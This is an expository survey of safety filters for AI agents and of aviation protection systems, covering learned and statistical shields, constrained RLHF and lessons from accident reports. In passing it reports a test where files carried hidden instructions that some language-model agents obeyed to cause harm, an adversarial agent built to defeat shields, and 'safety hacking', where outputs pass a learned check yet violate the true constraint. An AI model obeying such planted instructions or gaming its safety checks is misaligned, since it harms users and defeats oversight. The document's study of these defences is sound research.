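The car's model comes from physics. Distance and speed are enough to predict where it will stop, and slightly weaker brakes make it stop slightly later. For an agent, the designers choose which facts make up the state, and no physical law ensures that those facts are enough to predict what happens next. The dynamics depend on code, which an update can suddenly change. Small errors can also have large effects. For example, a command with one wrong folder name may delete a completely different set of files. This makes it hard to apply the bounds on model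 error used for CBFs, so researchers either train a network to predict failure or estimate the probability of each outcome.

### Training a filter to foresee harm

Most guardrails for language models recognise a dangerous output and block it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking is not always safe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer lets the car hit it. Their filter, ReGuard, therefore also learns a recovery action.

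The designers define a failure margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will have from then on if it does its best to avoid failure. If the best available steering clears an obstacle by 0.4 m, the value is 0.4. A negative value means the state is outside the safe set.

The filter learns a value Q for each action by repeated trials in a simulator. If z is the agent's text history, a the action, ℓ′ the margin afterwards and z′ the new history, the training target is

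Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ′ + γ·min{ℓ′, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

With γ = 1, this would be the smallest future margin. Standard learning algorithms need γ below 1 to converge, and Pandya and colleagues use 0.99, which makes the formula slightly optimistic. For example, if a car has 3 m of clearance until it crashes 0.2 m into an obstacle, Q is slightly positive eight actions before the crash, even though the crash is unavoidable. For their driving tasks, they use a variant with an extra term for reaching the goal, which lowers the value until the car gets there.

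ReGuard is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) fine-tuned so that its score for each possible piece of output text serves as Q. The filter allows an action if its Q is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. The filter needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so one filter can guard several agents.

Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the learned filter, though they suggest conformal prediction could supply one afterwards. Training requires a simulator that predicts harm reliably, and they acknowledge that many agent tasks don't have one.

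### Driving, shopping and giving advice

Pandya and colleagues chose a driving task because they could compare the filter with nearly ideal behaviour. A car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the agent receives a text description of the car's surroundings. At every step, the agent answers a multiple-choice question to steer left, right or straight on. In the first test, each recovery policy drove alone.

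| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| trained on the true positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| trained to copy that policy's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Three other untrained models reached the goal in 22% to 23% of runs. General-purpose models also judged proposed actions poorly. GPT-5 classified only 2% of safe actions as safe, and Llama-3.1-70B classified only 5% of unsafe actions as unsafe. GPT-5 was tested only with minimal reasoning, so the comparison may understate what general models can do.

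ReGuard's monitor correctly approved 99% of safe actions but caught only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would have failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates how well the recovery policy works, which is like the car's filter assuming stronger brakes than the car has.

They then used ReGuard to protect Llama agents of increasing size. ReGuard intervened only when its monitor predicted failure. They compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail that they retrained on the driving task. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because its refusals ended the simulation before the crash, and the agents reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because LlamaGuard predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash and often stepped in too late. ReGuard raised the success rate most,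 probably because its monitor and recovery policy were trained together.

In the shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The model ReGuard was trained from succeeded with five. Pandya and colleagues present ReGuard's gain over that model as an improvement of about 25 percentage points, but the difference is two carts and could easily be luck.

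In the third task, the filter could only advise a driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard stepped in as needed, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that followed only urgent-sounding advice, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The filter received the correct steering action as part of its input, so these runs mainly tested whether it could phrase advice persuasively, not whether it could work out what to advise.

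### Estimating a model from logs

Agents usually log their actions and the results, so engineers can estimate probabilities from the logs instead of building a simulator. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces each moment in an agent's log to a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often one combination follows another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on at the next step, so the estimated probability of this change is 17%. The program uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

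In simulated household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did originally. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. These results were measured and do not depend on a proof. Wang and colleagues also prove that their estimates are accurate given enough data, but their separate driving tests used only 30 recorded runs per scenario, far fewer than the proof requires. For the driving model, a factor in the general formula multiplies the required sample size by more than 10¹⁴.

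Their model describes the agent and its environment together. If a company replaces the language model, the new agent may turn on the stove more or less often, and the old estimates no longer apply. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid this by modelling only how the environment responds to each action. Their method works as follows:

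1. Engineers choose yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent may write" or "an irreversible command has run". The current combination of facts is the state.
2. They list the types of command the agent may issue, including one that stops the task and hands control to a person.
3. For every command in every state, they list the possible next states.
4. The program estimates the probability of each next state from logs and surrounds the estimate with a confidence set.
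5. It blocks commands until the highest possible risk over the whole task is within the permitted budget.

Suppose a command has k possible outcomes and n logged uses, R is the number of state and command pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the permitted chance that any of the confidence sets misses the truth. The set contains every distribution whose probabilities differ from the estimates by a total of at most

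β = √((2/n)·ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

With two outcomes, 100 pairs, 4,000 logged uses and 95% confidence, β is 0.064, so each probability may be off by up to 3.2 percentage points. The engineers must choose n before they look at the logs, because the agent's earlier results influence which commands it uses later. A command with too few logged uses gets the widest possible set, in which any listed outcome may have any probability.

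Let V_k(s) be the highest possible risk of irreversible harm with k commands left. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after a safe stop. Otherwise

V_k(s) = max over permitted commands a and distributions q in the confidence set of Σ q(s′)·V_{k−1}(s′)

Baheri and Wei assume the most harmful permitted command at every step, so repeated small risks add up. Pranger and Könighofer instead assume that the least risky action follows at every later step. Under Baheri and Wei's assumption, if each of ten commands has up to a 0.3% chance of causing harm, the bound on the total risk is about 3%. With confidence 1 − δ, this bound holds for any agent behind the shield, however it chooses its commands.

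The confidence set is wide, which is a practical problem when harm is rare. In the example above, if harm is on a command's list of outcomes, the set still allows a harm rate of up to 3.2% after 4,000 harmless uses. Lowering that bound to 0.3% would take about 460,000 logged uses, or about 2,500 with an interval designed for rare events, like the rule of three.

### Tests with scripted and language-model agents

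Baheri and Wei first tested the shield on a small grid whose true probabilities they knew. With 12,000 logged episodes, the shield's certified upper bound on risk was 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two log sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. The bound was quite conservative, however, and the first shield blocked half of all available moves.

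The second test used a simulated file system. An agent had to obtain confirmation before writing to a protected folder, and certain unauthorised combinations of commands counted as harm. Baheri and Wei built five shields from logs of 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never caused harm, then tested each shield against an agent designed to do as much harm as it could.

| Shield based on | Certified risk | Risk with the harmful agent | Commands blocked, over all states |
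|---|---|---|---|
| observed frequencies | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| behaviour of the scripted agent only | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| at least ten logged uses | none given | 0 | 80.2% |
| a Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| the confidence set | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed the task 99% of the time with every shield. The first two shields certified zero risk because they treated harm that was absent from the logs as impossible. The confidence-set shield blocked commands that the scripted agent had never used in a given state if their listed outcomes could lead to harm. Its zero risk therefore probably comes more from the engineers' list of outcomes than from the logged frequencies.

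The final experiment applied the same shield to the scripted agent and three open-weights language models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), with each model run at two randomness settings. Each of the seven resulting agents ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, a file contained a hidden instruction to do harm. Without the shield, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% across agents. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, which puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at 2% for each agent and 0.29% for their average.

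Without the shield, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the hidden instruction far enough to cause harm in 31 of 39 episodes. The shield blocked this every time and left the model's success rate unchanged at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield. This model tried to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked the change and prompted it for another command, it went back to get the confirmation. The smallest model never completed the task at the less random setting, with or without the shield.

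These runs are good evidence that the filter works as designed with agents that behave very differently. They are weaker evidence about real computer systems, because Baheri and Wei built the test environment and knew its possible outcomes. More episodes in the same environment would narrow the bounds on harm there, but they could not show that the list of outcomes is complete for an office network.

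### What "every controller" leaves fixed

The certificate covers any agent, including one trying to cause harm, but only in an environment that meets several conditions. One condition is that the chosen facts must contain everything in the history that affects the next result. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether results also depend on the state before the current one. The test found no problem in the full file-system model, and it detected one when they deliberately removed the fact that recorded confirmation. They say the test can refute a choice of facts but never confirm one.

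They also calculate how much a violation could increase the risk. If different histories behind the same state can change the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the certified risk rises by at most Tη/2 over T commands. For a ten-command task, η = 0.02 could add ten percentage points, twice the 5% risk budget in the file test. The largest difference they measured in that test was 0.08, which is no more than chance would produce, but the measurement was too imprecise to rule out a true difference of 0.02.

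The list of possible outcomes must also be complete. Suppose an update makes the "archive" command delete the originals. If the engineers did not list deletion as an outcome, the shield may still allow the command, just as the car's shield allowed approaches that were unsafe on wet leaves.

The environment must respond to a command in the same way whichever agent issues it. This is plausible for a file system but less so for people. If a manager approves half of one agent's requests, another agent that writes more convincing ones may get approval more often. Engineers would have to record the relevant differences in the state or the command.

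Stopping must always be possible and safe, which is a reasonable assumption for editing files but false for Pandya and colleagues' moving car. The definition of harm must also stay the same. For example, a shield designed to prevent deletion does not bound the risk of disclosing private data.

### When the cost model is learned

Constrained fine-tuning changes the language model itself and usually needs a different kind of model. The best-known method is Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, one network learns to score helpfulness and another, the *cost model*, learns to score harmfulness. Training then uses the Lagrangian method to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average learned cost below a limit.

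For a single answer to a question, there are no dynamics to get wrong, since the answer is the whole outcome. The uncertainty lies in the cost. If c is the true cost and ĉ the learned one, then

E[c] = E[ĉ] + E[c − ĉ]

where all the averages are over answers from the fine-tuned model. The constraint limits only the first term on the right. The second is the error in the cost model, and fine-tuning may increase it by favouring answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explicitly treats the true cost as unknown. It also notes that many methods replace a limit on every answer with a limit on the average, which is easier to train for.

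A fairly accurate cost model can still fail under optimisation. Suppose a language model produces 100 candidate answers, ten of which are harmful, and the cost model catches nine of them. Only one of the 91 remaining answers is harmful, but the system will choose it if it has the highest helpfulness score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this way of selecting answers and defines *safety hacking* as an output that passes the learned safety check but violates the true constraint.

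Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. After fine-tuning, their program uses separate prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average learned cost, and returns no model if the bound is above the limit. If the test's statistical assumptions hold and prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, the chance of returning a model whose average learned cost exceeds the limit is at most a figure the designers choose, such as 10%. The guarantee applies only to the learned cost, so it does not cover harm that the cost model misses.

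The location of the limit is also uncertain. Their cost model learns only from comparisons, with

probability that answer A is more harmful than B = 1/(1 + e^(ĉ(B) − ĉ(A)))

Adding 5 to every cost leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot establish that a cost of zero separates acceptable answers from harmful ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the cost of harmful answers and lower the cost of harmless ones, which can help set the zero point. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out but still use zero as the limit in their main test.

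In 30 trials, their method never returned a model whose average learned cost was above zero. This is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%, but the trials judged success with the same cost model that the method uses. In a separate test on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated their model's answer as more harmless than Safe RLHF's 46 times and less harmless 29 times. If the two models were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the test gives some evidence of an improvement beyond the learned score.

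Changing the form of the constraint does not by itself correct the cost model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the distribution of outcomes instead of their average. This may prevent many good answers from offsetting a few very bad ones, but only if the scores identify the bad ones. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets separate limits on the rates of harmful help and needless refusals, both as measured by a learned scorer. If such a scorer detected only half the harmful answers, a measured rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%.

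Constrained training can also fail to enforce its constraint. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tested constrained fine-tuning on an agent that handles simulated medical cases. The agent did better than one trained without separate constraints but still missed 82.1% of the referrals that patients needed. The paper states that the method gives no formal safety guarantee, partly because it only penalises violations. To keep training stable, the researchers also capped the penalty's multiplier, so the penalty could not keep rising until the agent met the constraint.

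For agents that act over several steps, errors in the cost and the dynamics can combine. *SafeDojo* (2026) fine-tunes robot controllers that take images and written instructions as input. It estimates reward and cost from imagined runs in a *world model*, a learned simulator, and applies the budget to the estimated cost. If the world model fails to predict that the robot's arm will hit a glass, even a perfect scorer will record no harm, and an imperfect scorer may also miss a collision that the world model predicts correctly.

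## Protection systems in service: aviation records and accident reports

Tests of safety filters last minutes or hours, and the experimenters choose most of the faults. By contrast, aircraft have for decades carried functions that override a command when a computer classifies it as unsafe, and official investigators reconstruct the serious failures in detail.

Engineers designed the rules for the functions described here directly, rather than deriving them from a barrier condition, as in a CBF filter, or computing them from a list of states, as in a synthesised shield. Like these newer methods, the functions require the computer to determine the aircraft's state from its sensors and to have a model that correctly separates dangerous states from safe ones.

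### Automatic recovery in the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's brain until he faints, and in cloud he may lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the company developed with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), entered service in 2014. It works as follows:

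1. Satellite positioning and the aircraft's own instruments supply its position and motion.
2. The computer predicts the flight path and compares it with a stored digital map of the terrain.
3. If the path leads into the ground, the system warns the pilot.
4. If the pilot does not react, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the pilot gets control back.

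The roll and pull-up are a fallback, as Hsu and colleagues use the term, and the safe set contains the states from which this manoeuvre still clears the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from impact when it rolled upright and climbed.

Acting so late leaves little room for error in the model. An aircraft diving at 45° and 250 m/s loses about 450 m of height while pulling out at 5 g, if its speed stays constant. At 4 g it loses about 590 m, and every second of delay before the pull-up adds another 177 m to the loss. If the map shows a hilltop 50 m too low, the clearance is 50 m smaller than the computer calculates.

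A large robustness margin would cover such errors, but the system's requirements allow only a small one. In order of priority, they are to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. The first forbids any manoeuvre that would exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger. The second lets pilots fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without interruption. Preventing collisions comes last, so the designers accept failing to prevent some crashes to avoid causing new ones. The conventional CBF filter in Vamsi and colleagues' race-car tests would have failed the first requirement, because it made a fairly safe planner crash more often.

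The second requirement probably also helped keep the system in use. Pilots can override it, and *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports that many at first disliked the idea of a computer flying their aircraft. Frequent needless pull-ups would have given them a good reason to turn it off.

In November 2022, Cremedas reported that the system had saved 11 F-16s, three F-22s and 15 people, by the Air Force Safety Center's count. Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the F-22 cases as a definite save. For F-16s alone, the company now counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The head of its Israeli division repeated those figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs,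 EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on two types of aircraft.

Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system, which can't be tested. The Safety Center told Popular Science that in two cases over Nevada, the pilots woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery. It still credits the system with saving them, which is reasonable given how little time an unconscious pilot has. The total is at least plausible. Shapiro reports that in 2016 the Air Force predicted from past accident rates that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life.

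The flight tests before deployment included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.18% per pull-up, if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions. The list of saves can't confirm that figure because it omits any crashes the system failed to prevent.

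The system's safe set also covers only collisions with the ground. Collisions between aircraft account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL, which has developed and flight-tested a combined system for both hazards. That system needs each aircraft to know where the others are, but when AFRL described it, the Air Force had no suitable encrypted data link to supply this state information.

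### One faulty unit among three

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traced this to faulty readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which air meets the wing. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The flight computers need an accurate value to prevent a stall, so the A330 has three units that supply it independently.

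Normally, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of them deviated strongly from the other two readings, the computers ignored the new values and used a stored one for 1.2 seconds. This removed a single short spike. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could arrive just as the computers stopped using the stored value, and they would use it as a valid reading.

This happened on Flight 72. Unit 1 began sending spikes, probably because its processor sometimes labelled one quantity as another. An altitude, for example, could arrive labelled as an angle. Two minutes later, the computers responded by pitching the aircraft down, as they might have if the wing had really been close to stalling. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

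The command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched to about 8.4° nose-down and lost 650 feet, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The manufacturer's peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not reveal the flaw in the algorithm. According to the accident summary *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, a redesign accidentally introduced the flaw after pre-certification flight tests had exposed a different problem. The faulty unit had built-in tests for almost every failure its makers had thought of, but none could detect the one that occurred.

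The ATSB knew of no other case in which the flaw had pitched an aircraft down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, and it found that this rate met the certification rules for a failure of this severity. One event in 28 million hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 6 million hours, which is still low.

The average rate is a poor guide to the risk on an individual aircraft, however. The unit's fault had appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation, or about once in 43 million hours. Two of those occurrences involved the same unit on the same aircraft, just over two years apart, which is at most about 18,000 hours of operation. The ATSB thought it likely that only a small number of units had a similar weakness.

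### A function with a single sensor

The A330's computers had three readings to compare. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor supplying MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21° too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the crew repeatedly corrected it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on a false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

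The evening before the Lion Air accident, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to an unwanted nose-down command, but the Indonesian investigators found that its assumptions about crews were wrong. Such a safety case therefore models the pilot as well as the aircraft, and the accidents exposed errors in both models.

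The revised MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. This comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong, but that matters less when the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. It would matter much more for the car 25 m from an obstacle, where a filter that switched itself off would allow a crash.

### Two sensors that agreed

A computer that reads three sensors can outvote a faulty one, as long as the other two are correct. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao in rain. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze during the climb, at an outside temperature of −35 °C. They stuck within half a degree of each other at about 4.5°, a normal value for that stage of the flight.

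The frozen angle-of-attack reading did no harm for several minutes. The A321's stall protection activates at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle. As the aircraft climbed and accelerated, the activation angle dropped to 4.2°, below the frozen value. The co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and sensibly disconnected the autopilot. But the protection activates at a lower angle in manual flight, so it took effect at once and pushed the nose down.

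The protection was designed to lower the nose until the measured angle fell back to the limit. The sensors were frozen, so the measured angle could not fall however far the nose dropped. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the captain took over. He pulled the stick fully back and levelled off 4,000 feet lower.

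His margin may have been small. Pulling the stick fully back commands the highest permitted angle, which was 5.8° when the protection activated. Because this was above the frozen reading of 4.5°, the computers raised the nose. The highest permitted angle falls as speed increases, and if it had dropped below 4.5°, the computers would have kept lowering the nose whatever the pilots did with the stick. Airbus warned operators a month later that this could happen.

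The third sensor was correct throughout, but while the computers accepted the other two, they used its reading only as a check and not to calculate the angle of attack. The computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far away. For example, if the two frozen sensors read 4.5° and the correct one reads 1.5°, the average is 3.5°, so the frozen sensors are 1° off and the correct one is 2° off. Whenever two sensors agree, the third is twice as far from the average, so if the two that agree are wrong, the check rejects the correct one first. On Flight 1829 this happened about a minute after the protection had pushed the nose down, so the rejection did not cause the dive, but it left the computers with only the two frozen sensors.

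The crew held the stick more than halfway back for almost an hour to keep the aircraft level. A fault message appeared for the third sensor. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit, and the crew did so, but nothing changed. The technicians then looked at all three values and suggested that the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit, which left the computers with too little data to run the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

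The emergency procedure that Airbus and the European regulator introduced in December 2014 works in the same way. If the symptoms appear, the crew must switch off two of the three data units, which disables the stall protection. Disabling it makes the crew safer, as long as they can recognise the fault and have enough height left to deal with it.

### Failures with a common cause

Two sensors that freeze together are a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose each of three sensors sticks on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, at least two stick on about three flights in 100 million. If water also gets into two of them and freezes on one flight in a million, it causes over 30 times as many double failures as independent faults do. A fourth sensor of the same type would not help much if the water reached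 it too.

The manufacturer examined the Lufthansa sensors while BFU observed, and found no damage or contamination that explained the freezing. The cause was clearer for an A320 that crashed into the Mediterranean off Perpignan in November 2008. AIN (2010) reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its sensors. According to Flight Safety Foundation, water entered two of them and froze three days later, soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. The crew was making a check flight with improvised procedures and did not notice that the sensors had frozen. When the pilots slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection, the stuck sensors prevented the protection from activating. Frozen sensors can therefore cause a needless intervention, as on the Lufthansa flight, or prevent a necessary one.

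The same fault that endangers an aircraft can also disable its protection system. In May 2023, an F-16 took off into cloud in South Korea and had a partial power failure 11 seconds later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024) reports the Air Force's finding that, within half a minute, the fault had disabled the inertial navigation system, the horizon lines on the pilot's display and Auto GCAS. The main and backup horizon instruments then disagreed, and the pilot became disoriented. He ejected safely at 710 feet.

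Disorientation is one of the main dangers that Auto GCAS is meant to counter. In this accident, the power failure both disoriented the pilot and disabled the system. The investigators could not find the source of the electrical fault, and their findings do not establish that a working Auto GCAS would have saved the aircraft. But multiplying the chance of disorientation by the chance of an Auto GCAS failure would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

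### A landing that the design did not allow for

A protection function can also make things worse when no sensor is faulty. On 7 February 2001, an A320 met vertical gusts and a rapid change in wind just before landing. Both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks to abandon the approach, but the stall protection reduced the nose-up command. The aircraft hit the runway at about 1,200 feet per minute, its nose gear collapsed, and it slid for about a kilometre. Aviation Safety Network quotes the investigators as concluding that the combination of gusts and simultaneous pilot inputs was "not considered in the design".

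As with the shield whose model left out the slide on wet leaves, adding more sensors would not have corrected the gap.

The same type of protection also prevents accidents, but those cases attract less attention. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection*, a report by France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes an A321 that lost speed on approach to Paris in 2012 without the crew noticing. The protection activated, and the aircraft was not damaged. The crew might have recovered without it, but even if it did prevent an accident, a list of accidents would not include the flight.

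### Why these records give no failure rate for newer methods

One well-documented failure can prove that a mechanism exists. Engineers can use these cases as tests and feed a new filter two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, one reading 21° too high, or two readings that stay frozen while the safe limit changes. Such inputs may exceed the sensor error that a CBF filter's guarantee allows for. A filter that fails one of these tests has a known fault, but passing them does not establish how often it will fail.

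To turn failures into a rate, engineers also need to know how many flights went well. Shapiro reports that Auto GCAS already worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003, Pete Mapes, a pilot and doctor, found that the study behind the decision listed accidents without flying hours. After adding the hours, he found that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. His work led the Air Force to approve the system.

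Even knowing the hours flown may not be enough to estimate a failure rate. After the Lufthansa incident, BFU received analyses from several sources of how often angle-of-attack sensors had stuck. It could not simply combine the results, because the analyses used different algorithms that it did not fully know. The F-16 figures count successful recoveries, but a failure rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not. A separate rate of needless interventions would require a count of those interventions.

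Even a precise rate for Airbus's stall protection would not apply to a CBF filter or a shield, because the rate depends on Airbus's code, how often those particular sensors freeze, how mechanics clean them and how crews react. A new filter could be better or worse in any of these respects, and it has no service record to show which.

Software changes also limit how long a record stays useful. By November 2009, Airbus had installed a revised angle-of-attack algorithm on all of Qantas's A330s, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. The millions of hours that A330s flew with the old algorithm provide little evidence about faults in the new one. A filter based on a neural network would have the same problem after each retraining. Even a small update could make the old record invalid, since the flaw on Flight 72 entered the A330 through a correction to an earlier version.

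## Whether such guarantees can suffice for high-consequence use

When a filter has no relevant service record, the case for using it has to rely on its proof. In *high-consequence use*, where a single failure can kill people or do comparable, irreversible harm, the proof has to justify a high degree of confidence. A short probability calculation shows how much it can justify.

Let F be a failure during some period of use, and let A mean that the system model is adequate throughout that period. Then

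P(F) = P(F | A)·P(A) + P(F | not A)·P(not A) ≤ P(F | A) + P(not A)

A proof bounds only P(F | A), the probability of failure given that the model is adequate. It does not bound P(not A), the probability that the model is inadequate. If the first is 10⁻⁹ and the second is 1%, the bound on the total probability of failure is just over 1%. Improving the proof to 10⁻¹² lowers that total bound by less than one part in a million.

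The bound is pessimistic, because a wrong model need not lead to a crash. If an inadequate model caused a failure only one time in a thousand, the risk would be about 10⁻⁵, which is still ten thousand times the proved figure. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same equation to calculations of very unlikely catastrophes. It also answers the objection that doubt could just as well lower the estimate. When an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, the risk if that argument is flawed will almost always be higher, so doubt raises the estimate.

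Adequacy is a weaker requirement than correctness. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features with the required precision. If a model assumes that a car brakes at 8 m/s² and the car actually brakes at 9 m/s², the model is incorrect but adequate. If the car brakes at only 7.2 m/s², the model is inadequate unless the designers allowed for the shortfall.

If the braking model is wrong for a design, it is wrong for every car of that design, so the probability that the model is wrong also cannot be treated as a failure rate. If a fleet drives ten million hours a year with a proved risk of 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour, and the model is adequate, it should expect one crash in a hundred years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is inadequate and that the cars then crash once in 10,000 hours, or 1,000 times a year. The average over both cases is about ten crashes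 a year, but neither case produces that rate. In the bad case the first crash would probably come within a day or so, and the company could then withdraw the cars. Withdrawal after the first failure does not help where that failure is already a disaster, as it might be at a chemical plant next to a town.

Doubt about a guarantee can concern the background theory, the model built from it or the calculations, which Ord and colleagues treat separately. For a safety filter, Newton's laws are hardly in question, but the braking figure and the mathematics are. Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation, partly because hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. Mistakes also occur in control theory, where So, Clark and Fan in 2023 refuted a 2020 theorem on stochastic barrier functions. Software can check a proof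 mechanically, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. Such a check removes most of the doubt about the calculations, but it cannot show whether the braking figure is correct.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. Suppose engineers derive the stopping distance from equations and also measure it on worn cars, and each method has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but stays near 1% if the errors come mostly from faults in a speed sensor that both methods rely on.

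### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

The usual aviation target for each catastrophic failure condition is one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this comes from an overall objective of less than one accident in ten million hours, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. A proof that a car will not hit the obstacle ahead covers at most one such condition.

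The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, standardised the criteria for assessing systems on transport aircraft, including flight controls. The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has one section on calculating the average probability per flight hour and another on justifying the assumptions and data, so an applicant has to defend more than the calculated probability.

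By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. One car driving continuously would need over 340,000 years. A million cars each driving an hour a day would need about eight years. The software could not change during that time, and passengers would be riding in cars not yet shown to meet the target.

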